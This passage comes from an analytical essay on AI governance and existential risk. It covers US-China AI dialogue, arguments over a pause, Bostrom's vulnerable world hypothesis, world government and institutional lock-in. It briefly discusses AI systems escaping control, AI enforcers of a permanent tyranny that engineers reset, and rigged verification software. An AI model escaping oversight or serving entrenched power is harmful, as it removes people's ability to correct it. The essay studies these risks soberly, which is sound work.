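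Talks between Washington and Beijing matter more. Under President Biden, the two governments held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI as part of their trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

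*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The governments can issue a declaration despite this difference, but a treaty would require them to agree on which systems it covers.

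The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other without orders. But public statements don't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. A government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals a weakness or a secret capability.

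Mengesha offers two useful models from other fields. Nuclear regulators classify accidents in a standard way, so nobody has to argue about terms during a crisis, and international health rules set deadlines for reporting outbreaks. Mengesha also wants governments and companies to file plans in advance for what they would do in particular scenarios. Each side could then see how the other intends to respond, without needing foreign inspectors.

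Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This looks like a sensible next step, because each government could impose the same duties on its own companies. But those duties would not cover systems that developers use privately and never release.

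Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. This goes further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this new commitment. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control".

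Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or could approve a whole operation at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise. Monitoring would be very difficult, because an army could remove a human approval step from its software without outward sign. The promise may still hold for a while, since neither side wants a machine to start a war by mistake. It would be under most strain during a war, when waiting for a human could mean losing to a faster enemy.

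Cooperation has not slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

Within the United States, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't apply to Chinese companies. It might still help a later treaty if auditors learn to examine models without leaking secrets, because international inspectors could use the same methods.

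### Would a pause hand the lead to a rival?

Opponents of a pause argue that a country that paused alone would fall behind and that nobody could enforce a joint pause. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks.

The first objection is strongest against a long pause by one country. A country that is a year ahead could stop for six months and probably still be ahead, unless its rival stole its models. Bessent believes that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, which suggests that the United States could pause briefly and stay ahead, although a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models. But a short pause might be too brief to make anything safer.

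If both countries paused, neither would lose its position unless the other cheated, and even imperfect enforcement could discourage cheating. If a country could hide only 5% of its chips, a training run that takes three months with all of them would take five years. Inspectors with a 5% chance of finding the run each month would have about a 95% chance of finding it before it finished. Better training methods would shorten the run and give inspectors less time, so the objection that a country could cheat becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts.

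Supporters of a pause reply that a lead in AI is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built. In the racing models of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors can keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. A government that shared MIRI's view would have no reason to cheat, because a secret superintelligence would kill its own citizens too. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good", and a government that believes this has little reason to give up a lead. Better evidence about the danger could help a treaty more than better inspections, provided both governments believed it. The UN panel might help provide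 that evidence, although American opposition makes the panel less likely to persuade Washington.

### If an agreement ended

American policy on AI could change when Trump's term ends in January 2029, and relations with China currently depend a great deal on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dialogue with permanent staff and regular meetings would be more likely to survive a change of leader.

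The end of a pause could also be unusually dangerous. If a treaty limited training but not chip production, and the number of chips doubled every year, each side would have eight times as many after three years. Whoever left first could make several years' progress at once, and each side would know that the other could do the same. The temptation to leave would grow every year. A pause of more than a few months would therefore need limits on chip production as well as training, which would require the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands.

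## Does lasting safety require a world government?

Any treaty can lose a member, and with a destructive enough technology a single defector or terrorist group might cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether humanity could survive such a technology without much stronger government than it has now. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

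Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object are enough. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would eventually get out, and someone would use it.

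### The argument

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will sooner or later give people capabilities that are almost certain to lead to devastation, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is his name for the present world order, in which:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things;
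- no reliable mechanism solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake;
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from losing that many people, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe.

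Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear bomb anyone can make | A few people with destructive motives | Preventive policing in every country |
| Weapons that let whoever strikes first win almost unharmed | Powerful states | Global governance |
| Much worse global warming | Millions of people who each do slight harm | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
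| A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who miscalculate | More caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

A world government could miscalculate, as American scientists did in 1954 when they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and it yielded 15.

### Will anyone invent a black ball?

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable. No civilization appears to have destroyed itself with its own invention, but that is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to record it if humanity had done so.

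The premise is persuasive because it sets no time limit. If each century of research had a 1% chance of producing a black ball, the chance of finding one would pass 50% after about 69 centuries. But people also invent defences, which can remove a vulnerability. Cheap protection against all airborne diseases, for example, would make many engineered pathogens much less dangerous.

Research also doesn't have to continue in every direction. Bostrom thinks stopping all of it would be unrealistic and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, he advises against work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier bomb-making. Delaying a dangerous technology helps most when a defence against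 it is being developed.

### Would anyone use it?

Very few people want to kill everyone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but most of them would lack the skill, patience or equipment. If one in a thousand of them could build the weapon, about eight people would remain. Those eight could not devastate civilization, by Bostrom's definition, with one city-destroying bomb each, but they could with a pathogen that can kill billions.

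Some groups do try to get weapons that could cause mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought both nuclear and biological weapons, and killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite having money and trained scientists, it failed to cause mass death, which shows how hard such weapons have been to make.

Halving the number of would-be attackers would reduce the risk by much less than half. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so Bostrom treats each tenfold step in destructiveness as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed to cause one lies between the reduced number and the original. That range is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the uncertainty covers three to six steps, the halving removes 5% to 10% of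 the risk.

### Could existing institutions cope?

Governments have kept nuclear weapons to nine states and, as far as anyone knows, out of the hands of terrorists, helped by the scarcity of the materials. Bostrom accepts that narrower measures could do something similar for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory owning a machine, and some laboratories could require background checks for staff.

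Because of the word "sufficiently", the hypothesis supports no more control than a given technology requires. If licensing DNA machines were enough to deal with a particular pathogen, the hypothesis would support only licensing. Only the worst technologies, those that need few materials and little skill, would require something close to total surveillance.

Bostrom's best reply is that a laboratory might publish a result that a blogger turns into instructions within days, while negotiating a treaty and building a reliable policing system each take years. The officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed gave this argument some support. Several thought that governments act on catastrophic risks only after a disaster, and a UN official said of pandemics in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

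### What total surveillance could achieve

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software watches for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

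The greater difficulty is accuracy. Surveillance is least dependable against technologies that would let one person kill billions, which are also the best case for it. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and a system catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter it caught, and would still miss 80 plotters. Missing 80 might be tolerable if each could destroy one building. If any plotter could start a pandemic that killed billions, a 90% chance of stopping them all would require the system's chance of missing each one to be no more than about 1 in 76,000.

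Better social control within states wouldn't solve rivalry between them. Bostrom notes that it may have made wars between them worse, because modern states could tax, conscript and persuade their people so effectively. He turns to global governance partly for this reason, and partly because a country that refused to monitor its citizens could become a haven for plotters.

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, examines Bostrom's assumptions one at a time and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. Bostrom doesn't say that it is, and a commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often miss this. The commenter reads his claim as being about what people would need if a sufficiently deadly technology appeared. But Bostrom also argues that it might be too late to act once the technology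 appears, which makes the claim less hypothetical than the commenter suggests. He says little about the drawbacks of either remedy and leaves the overall judgement open.

### Is world government coming anyway?

Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance will probably emerge whether or not anyone sets out to prevent extinction. They define this as institutions that greatly reduce war between states, settle disputes through an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a world state or a close union of independent countries. They find theorists in all three main schools of international relations who expect one.

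After 1945, some realists concluded that lasting safety requires a world government. A small state with nuclear weapons can destroy a large one, so no state can protect its people by its own strength. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Neither has happened in almost eighty years. The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons make anarchy among states too dangerous, but thinks states can escape it by restraining one another's weapons without handing them to a central ruler.

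The constructivist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, and guesses it will take about 200 years. In his account, people and nations want recognition, which means being accepted as both equal and distinct. Domination can't provide it for long, because the dominated resist and respect from someone you look down on is worth little. As states recognize one another, they fight for more limited aims and then cooperate against the few that still attack others. But any state can abandon such an arrangement. Only a world state with a monopoly on organized force could make recognition a right, so Wendt thinks every other arrangement will eventually break down.

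The desire for recognition has so far mostly led to more states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonized peoples wanted governments of their own. Wendt allows for setbacks and could count decolonization as progress towards equality, so it isn't clear what evidence within the next century would prove him wrong.

Liberal theorists expect trade, institutions and democracy to reinforce one another. Trade makes war more expensive and creates a demand for shared rules, while democracies rarely fight each other. The most encouraging example is France and Germany, which pooled their coal and steel in the 1950s so that war between them would become "not only unthinkable but materially impossible", as the French foreign minister Robert Schuman put it. Both now belong to the European Union, and war between them is hard to imagine.

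Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and infer that a world system, if it is likely at all, should arrive within a few centuries. But trade had reached about 61% in 2008, so nearly all of that growth came before then. And Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

The agreement among the three schools is weaker than it looks, because Jebari and Adler chose writers who predict a world system, and many others in those schools don't. The three accounts also disagree about what will happen and why, so they can't all be right. Still, it would be rash to rule out a world system. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking who would come to control the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Persian and Byzantine empires, and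 nobody would have thought of Islam.

### How much safer would a united world be?

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that unity would help enough. A world government would care about everyone, while a national government cares about its own citizens. But the government of a country with 5% of humanity already cares about a twentieth of the people a world government would, so uniting countries of at least that size could make extinction at most about twenty times as important to those in charge. Only India and China are that large. The factor is about six for China, which has 17% of humanity, and about 24 for the United States, whose share Jebari and Adler give as 4.2%.

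Thorstad is right that even twenty times as much concern falls short of what a time of perils requires. In the earlier calculation, replacing twenty separate states with one planner cut the hazard by a factor of eleven, which would bring a risk of 20% per century down to about 2%. Even if the later risk were 1% per century, the precaution in Thorstad's earlier example would be worth only 1.6 centuries of human life, compared with 16 at 0.1%.

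Jebari and Adler reply that the main gain would come from ending rivalry. Great powers would value safety more, and they would also lose their reasons to build dangerous weapons, hide accidents and rush new technology into use. This is a good reply to Thorstad's calculation, which leaves rivalry out. In the earlier example of a race to deploy AI, rivalry led states to deploy it for a prize one fifth the size that a planner would have required.

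The reply is enough only if rivalry causes nearly all the danger. The table below starts from Ord's one in six per century and assumes that a world system begins at once and never ends:

| Share of the risk it removes | Remaining risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 50% | 8.3% | 42% | about 1 in 6,000 |
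| 90% | 1.7% | 85% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.17% | 98% | 85% |

Removing 90% of the risk would make the next thousand years fairly safe, but a very long future requires removing something closer to 99%. Rivalry might plausibly account for 90% of the risk, but 99% is hard to believe, because a united world could still build an AI system it failed to control, and terrorists could still release a pathogen. Jebari and Adler say their argument applies to survival over the coming centuries and perhaps millennia, but may not apply to a future of a billion years.

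A delay would reduce these chances. If the risk stays at one in six per century until Wendt's world state arrives in 200 years, humanity has only a 69% chance of surviving until then.

Jebari and Adler define a world system partly by its success in reducing war and easing cooperation, so such a system reduces risk almost by definition. A real world government might not meet that definition. People who once fought wars between countries could instead fight for control of the single government, and they would have more to gain than from controlling any state in history. China's Taiping Rebellion, a civil war, killed at least 20 million people in the nineteenth century.

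### Could one state rule the world?

John Mearsheimer thinks no state can conquer the world because armies have great difficulty invading and holding territory across an ocean, a problem he calls the "stopping power of water." In his view, a state can dominate its own region but not the others. Jebari and Adler answer that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle than it was for the British Empire.

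They are probably right about distance, but nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle to conquest than water. A conqueror who can reach Moscow or Beijing still has to survive nuclear retaliation. Conquest would become more realistic if one country learned to block nuclear missiles and the others didn't, a possibility that Assadi raises.

Assadi also considers a sudden spurt of economic growth in one country, perhaps through AI. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15%. He suggests that with a similar acceleration, a country that starts at 15% might reach, for example, 95%. The British example supports a smaller rise. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, which would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Reaching 95% would require about 108-fold relative growth. A country with 76% of world output would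 still be far stronger than any in history, and Bostrom notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory provide the stabilization required by his argument.

### A tyranny with no outside

A world government could also cause an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes a "world in chains", in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose reasoning Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state would be unusually hard to escape because its rulers and officials would have no outside world to show them directly that people could live better. Caplan adds that they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival, and could even stay in power simply by avoiding all change.

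Past tyrannies faced outside pressure. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Soviet citizens and leaders could see that the West was richer. Tyrannies have also changed when leaders died and their successors wanted something different. Assadi points out that technology might remove this weakness too. Rulers might learn to stop ageing, or hand enforcement to AI systems that could keep the same goals indefinitely and that engineers could reset if they drifted.

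Caplan's argument doesn't show that such a state would last forever. Hanson has suggested that a world government might decay because it has no competitors, much as old companies and legal systems do. Decay could bring the regime down, or it could leave the regime in power but unable to deal with the next pandemic.

Tools for preventing catastrophe would also be useful to a tyrant. Bostrom accepts that building a surveillance system and leaving it mostly unused would create "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, and showing officials only the information they need. Rulers may also use fear of catastrophe as an excuse for tyranny. Davidson, in *Apocalypse from Below*, defends some uses of apocalyptic thinking but warns that it encourages an authoritarian view of history.

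Whether a world government is worth the risk of tyranny depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without one. If the risk of extinction is one in six per century and a world government would remove 90% of it, then on grounds of existential risk alone, the government would be worth having as long as its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny stayed below about 15% per century. If the risk of extinction is only 1% per century, that limit falls to 0.9%, or about one chance in 11,000 per year, and nobody could be confident that any government is that safe.

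Bostrom sets a low threshold for devastation, the loss of 15% of the world's people. Humanity could recover from that, terrible as it would be, but not from a permanent tyranny. Anyone who accepts some risk of permanent tyranny to control a technology therefore has to show that the technology threatens equally permanent harm.

### Restraint without a ruler

Bostrom's argument requires a reliable way to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilization, but not a world parliament that sets taxes or runs schools. Weaker arrangements might therefore be enough for some dangers.

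As Jebari and Adler describe Deudney's proposal, states would reduce their arsenals, separate the parts and slow down the steps needed to use what remains. Using a weapon would require several authorities to agree, so no single ruler could seize the system. If five authorities must all agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly agreeing during a crisis, the chance that all five do so is 0.001%.

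Vetoes work well when the safest thing is to do nothing, as with nuclear weapons, but badly when safety requires action. If the same five authorities each independently have a 90% chance of rightly agreeing to close a dangerous laboratory, they will all agree only 59% of the time. Deudney's design therefore suits nuclear weapons much better than pathogens, though different rules could cover each. States would also have to accept the design, and the Baruch Plan failed partly because states disagreed over who should disarm first.

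Assadi looks at these alternatives because he is worried about what competition does over a very long time. His example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they won the fights over territory. Almost everyone eventually became a farmer although nobody had decided that humanity should farm. An "evolutionary future" is one in which competition again takes the world somewhere that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi thinks three things could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can ignore its competitors. If none of them comes about, he finds it hard to see how people could choose their future, so

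P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier solutions have failed. Someone who puts each at 60% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 22% or more. To get the lower bound under 1%, they would have to put each at about 21% or less. The formula is simple and the inputs are guesses, but it does show that dismissing the problem takes a good deal of confidence in at least one solution.

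Strong coordination has to overcome the secrecy and broken promises that make arms control difficult. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else, and that governments could deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty. Rivals might also build robots together to enforce an agreement. However, verification software can be rigged. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, contestants had to write software for an imaginary nuclear inspection that looked correct to expert reviewers but gave false results. The winning program accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

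Where defence is easier than attack, countries can protect themselves without an international agreement. People on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. Vaccines and clean indoor air could protect a country from some pathogens whatever its neighbours did. But defence would also protect a cruel government from its neighbours, and strong borders don't protect against an AI system that escapes control in another country and threatens everyone. Bostrom warns that for some technologies the attacker may keep the advantage however far science advances.

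Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination than a world government. That seems right as long as only a few states can build the dangerous technologies. If a treaty fails, governments can negotiate another, but people under a failed world government might never get a second attempt. The case for a world government would become much stronger if small groups gained the power to kill billions and some states refused to stop them.

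## Do institutions founded now affect outcomes centuries later?

In 1787 John Adams predicted that the institutions Americans were creating "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He concluded, as quoted by Assadi, that they therefore had to begin right. Two years later Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because the dead should not govern the living. Existential-risk strategists have the same disagreement on a larger scale. If institutions outlast their founders by centuries, how they are founded could protect or trap a great many people.

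### How long do constitutions last?

Most national constitutions are meant to bind later generations, but most don't last even one generation. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 constitutional systems that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. States had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. That is a loss of about 3.3% a year, roughly the rate at which international organizations ceased to exist in the 1940s. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe but only 12.4 in Latin America, and lifespans have shortened since the First World War.

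Very few constitutions have lasted a century. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) puts the number at 14 out of 900, though many of the others are too young to have done so. The risk of a constitution ending seems to peak at about fifteen years and then fall steadily, according to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009).

Elkins and colleagues trace most of these constitutional deaths to presidents and other executives who want more power than the constitution gives them. Courts have no army, so the limits hold only if enough people resist together, and a written text helps because everyone can see what counts as a violation. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. He declared it void in 1937, when it was three years old and had few defenders.

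Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, because an executive who can change the rules legally has less reason to discard them. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedures to estimate how often politicians would amend it. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also lasted longer when courts had the power to reinterpret the text. Approval by the public or an elected convention helped in democracies but not in dictatorships.

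The gap between 70% and 13% depends partly on how survival is defined. A constitution counts as surviving if politicians follow its own amendment procedure, however much of the text they change. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution this way several times. Norway's constitution of 1814 originally barred Jews from the kingdom. It survived because parliament amended it, removing that ban in 1851.

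Conversely, a way of ruling can outlast the texts that describe it. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, while its government mostly stayed authoritarian.

The US Constitution has lasted even though it lacks most of the features that predict a constitution's survival. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and died at 122. Its survival is therefore a weak reason to copy its design when founding an institution meant to last.

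### Can an institution matter after it has gone?

An institution might still shape the distant future if its effects outlive it. Economists have looked for such effects in colonial history. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Europeans settled where few of them died of disease, and set up secure property rights for themselves there. Where many died, they argued, colonial governments mainly extracted wealth, and rulers after independence often kept these arrangements.

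Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had to rule out the possibility that rich countries simply acquire better institutions. They therefore used the death rates of early Europeans to predict how well each of 64 former colonies protected property in the late twentieth century, on a ten-point scale. If those old death rates affect modern income only through institutions, the predicted scores can reveal what institutions do. Each extra point raised the logarithm of income per person by about 0.94. Chile scored about 2.2 points more than Nigeria, which implies that institutions alone would make it

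e<sup>0.94 × 2.2</sup> ≈ 8

times as rich. The assumption about death rates is the weak point, because settlers also brought schooling and skills. David Albouy added in 2012 that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from their own territory. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that their result held when they capped the most extreme figures.

Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) combined shipping records with records of enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people slave traders took from each African country between 1400 and 1900. A country that lost ten times as many people relative to its land area was about a fifth poorer in 2000. Earlier poverty is unlikely to explain this, because the traders took more people from the more densely populated and prosperous areas. Nunn suggests that raiding destroyed trust and prevented larger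 states from forming.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that results like these are much less certain than they look. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in climate, disease and much else, so 64 countries provide fewer than 64 independent pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly simulated 250 towns with two unrelated variables, one "historical" and one "modern", each with similar values in nearby towns. An ordinary test found a significant relationship between them 38% of the time, when the rate should have been about 5%.

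They then reanalysed one leading result from each of 30 published studies, controlling for broad geographical patterns and, in most cases, using a stricter test. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level. In the colonial study, the estimated effect fell by more than half, and the probability of getting a result that strong by chance rose from below 0.1% to 21%. In the slave trade study, where they also controlled for malaria, that probability rose from 0.3% to 9%.

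Conley and Kelly stress that they haven't shown that the effects are absent. Their stricter test often groups the data into only four large regions. An effect three times its standard error would pass an ordinary test about 85% of the time, but would pass a four-region test only about half the time. Defenders of the original studies can also reply that colonial rule followed geography, so controlling for geography removes some of the history. Both replies are fair, but they leave open whether the effects are real.

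Korea provides clearer evidence that founding choices matter. The United States and the Soviet Union divided a country with one language and a shared history in 1945, and income per person in the South is now more than twenty times that in the North. But the division is only about eighty years old and both sets of institutions are still in force, so Korea can't show whether effects last for centuries or outlast the institutions that caused them. Even if the colonial and slave trade results are right, the people responsible did not intend the effects on incomes today, and a long-run strategy depends on founders being able to predict the effects of their choices.

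### Settlements after great wars

Path dependence means that an early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt later, even if they were once just as good. Once everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver gains by switching alone. Sweden switched to the right in 1967, but this took years of preparation and a government that could order everyone to switch on the same night.

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry applied similar reasoning to the settlements after major wars. The winner knows that its advantage will shrink. It can use its power to take what it wants now, or accept rules that limit its power in return for the weaker states' cooperation. The weaker states get some protection from domination, and the winner gets an order that may still suit it after its power declines. As governments and businesses adapt to the rules, leaving becomes harder.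 Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this bargain because others can see how they make decisions and have more reason to believe their promises.

Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and takes the survival of the Western institutions after the Cold War as evidence for his theory. Realists can answer that those institutions were held together by American power, which grew when the Soviet Union collapsed. The recent American withdrawals from international bodies are a harder test of the theory, because the bargain he describes depends on the founding state continuing to think that restraint is worthwhile.

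### The Security Council veto

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept their veto for more than eighty years, even though the balance of power among countries has changed greatly. Britain and France lost their empires. Germany and Japan, which were defeated in 1945, have long had larger economies than either. India, which was still under British rule when the UN Charter was signed, now has more people than any other country.

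The choice of permanent members for the UN Security Council depended partly on circumstances at the time. President Roosevelt suggested Brazil as a sixth permanent member in 1944, but British and Soviet negotiators objected, and Latin America has never had a permanent seat. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states attacked the veto. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a draft of the charter in front of them to show that rejecting the veto would destroy the charter.

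Amending the UN Charter requires approval from two thirds of the UN's members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto. The UN's members enlarged the Council from 11 seats to 15 in the 1960s, but only by adding temporary seats without vetoes.

The veto may also have lasted because it is useful. It keeps the Council from ordering military action against a nuclear power, and it gives the strongest states a reason to stay in the UN. Germany, Japan and Italy all left the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, but no permanent member has left the UN. This argument supports giving great powers some protection better than it supports giving it to these five members. A rule's survival is good evidence of its quality only if people could easily have changed it, and the veto's survival mostly shows that at least one of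 the five wants to keep it.

Even this rigid rule has changed in practice. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important decisions, but since the 1940s the Security Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. The five permanent members could tolerate the reinterpretation because it let them express disapproval without blocking a decision.

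### Could future technology make institutions permanent?

These records may be a poor guide to institutions run by advanced AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue from several premises that such institutions could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of ending of about one in 1.4 million, nearly 50,000 times lower than the rate for constitutions.

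**People could store the founders' goals without losing information.** This is the strongest part of the argument. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance per year of corrupting any given digit, and a computer corrects every digit each year by majority vote. With five copies, the majority has about a one in 100,000 chance per year of being wrong about a digit. With fifteen, the chance is less than one in a trillion. But the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and a war or a software fault could damage many at once. Perfect storage also doesn't settle what the words mean, as the treatment of "concurring votes" shows. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's answer is to preserve minds as well as texts, so that a later official could consult an AI system that understands the goals as the founders did.

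**AI systems would carry out those goals faithfully.** Engineers could keep resetting the systems to their original goals, as they could in a permanent tyranny. But nobody yet knows how to give an advanced system exactly the goals its designers intend. A system that engineers keep resetting may also cope badly with new situations. Germany's constitution of 1871 gave 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, and a system that followed that text exactly would have had no guidance on the internet. An institution could let its systems learn facts while protecting their goals, though it is unclear how cleanly anyone can separate the two.

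Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that no rival could overthrow the institution if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it at the start. That condition is very demanding, because great powers rarely agree on anything important. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the problem of rivals would return whenever civilizations from different planets met.

**Someone would choose to lock in their values.** A group with enough power could decide that its values should never change, or a government could make them permanent step by step in the name of safety. Many people would prefer to leave later generations free, but that preference won't prevent lock-in if even one powerful group wants it and the others don't resist in time.

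In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that early advantages could last even if nobody deliberately locked them in. Leaders might live indefinitely, people might design their successors to share their values, and defenders of distant star systems might always be able to hold off attackers. The argument therefore depends less on any one technology, but all these mechanisms are untested, and some could work against each other. For example, several groups with permanent leaders and unbeatable defences would preserve their differences instead of one set of values.

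The lock-in argument therefore shows that extreme durability may become possible. It gives much weaker grounds for predicting that lock-in will happen, and weaker still for expecting today's treaties to determine what gets locked in. To have that effect, an institution founded now would have to survive until advanced AI arrived and still have influence over those who controlled it. If advanced AI arrives within decades, the institution would not have to survive very long.

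### Begin right, or stay open to change?

Adams's advice and Jefferson's suit different beliefs about later generations. Suppose founders have a probability *p* of designing a good institution. If it is permanent, the chance that it is good in the distant future is still *p*. If people can revise it, let *a* be the yearly chance that they repair a bad version and *b* the yearly chance that they spoil a good one. In the long run, the revisable institution is good a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. Revision is the better choice if

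a/b > p/(1 − p).

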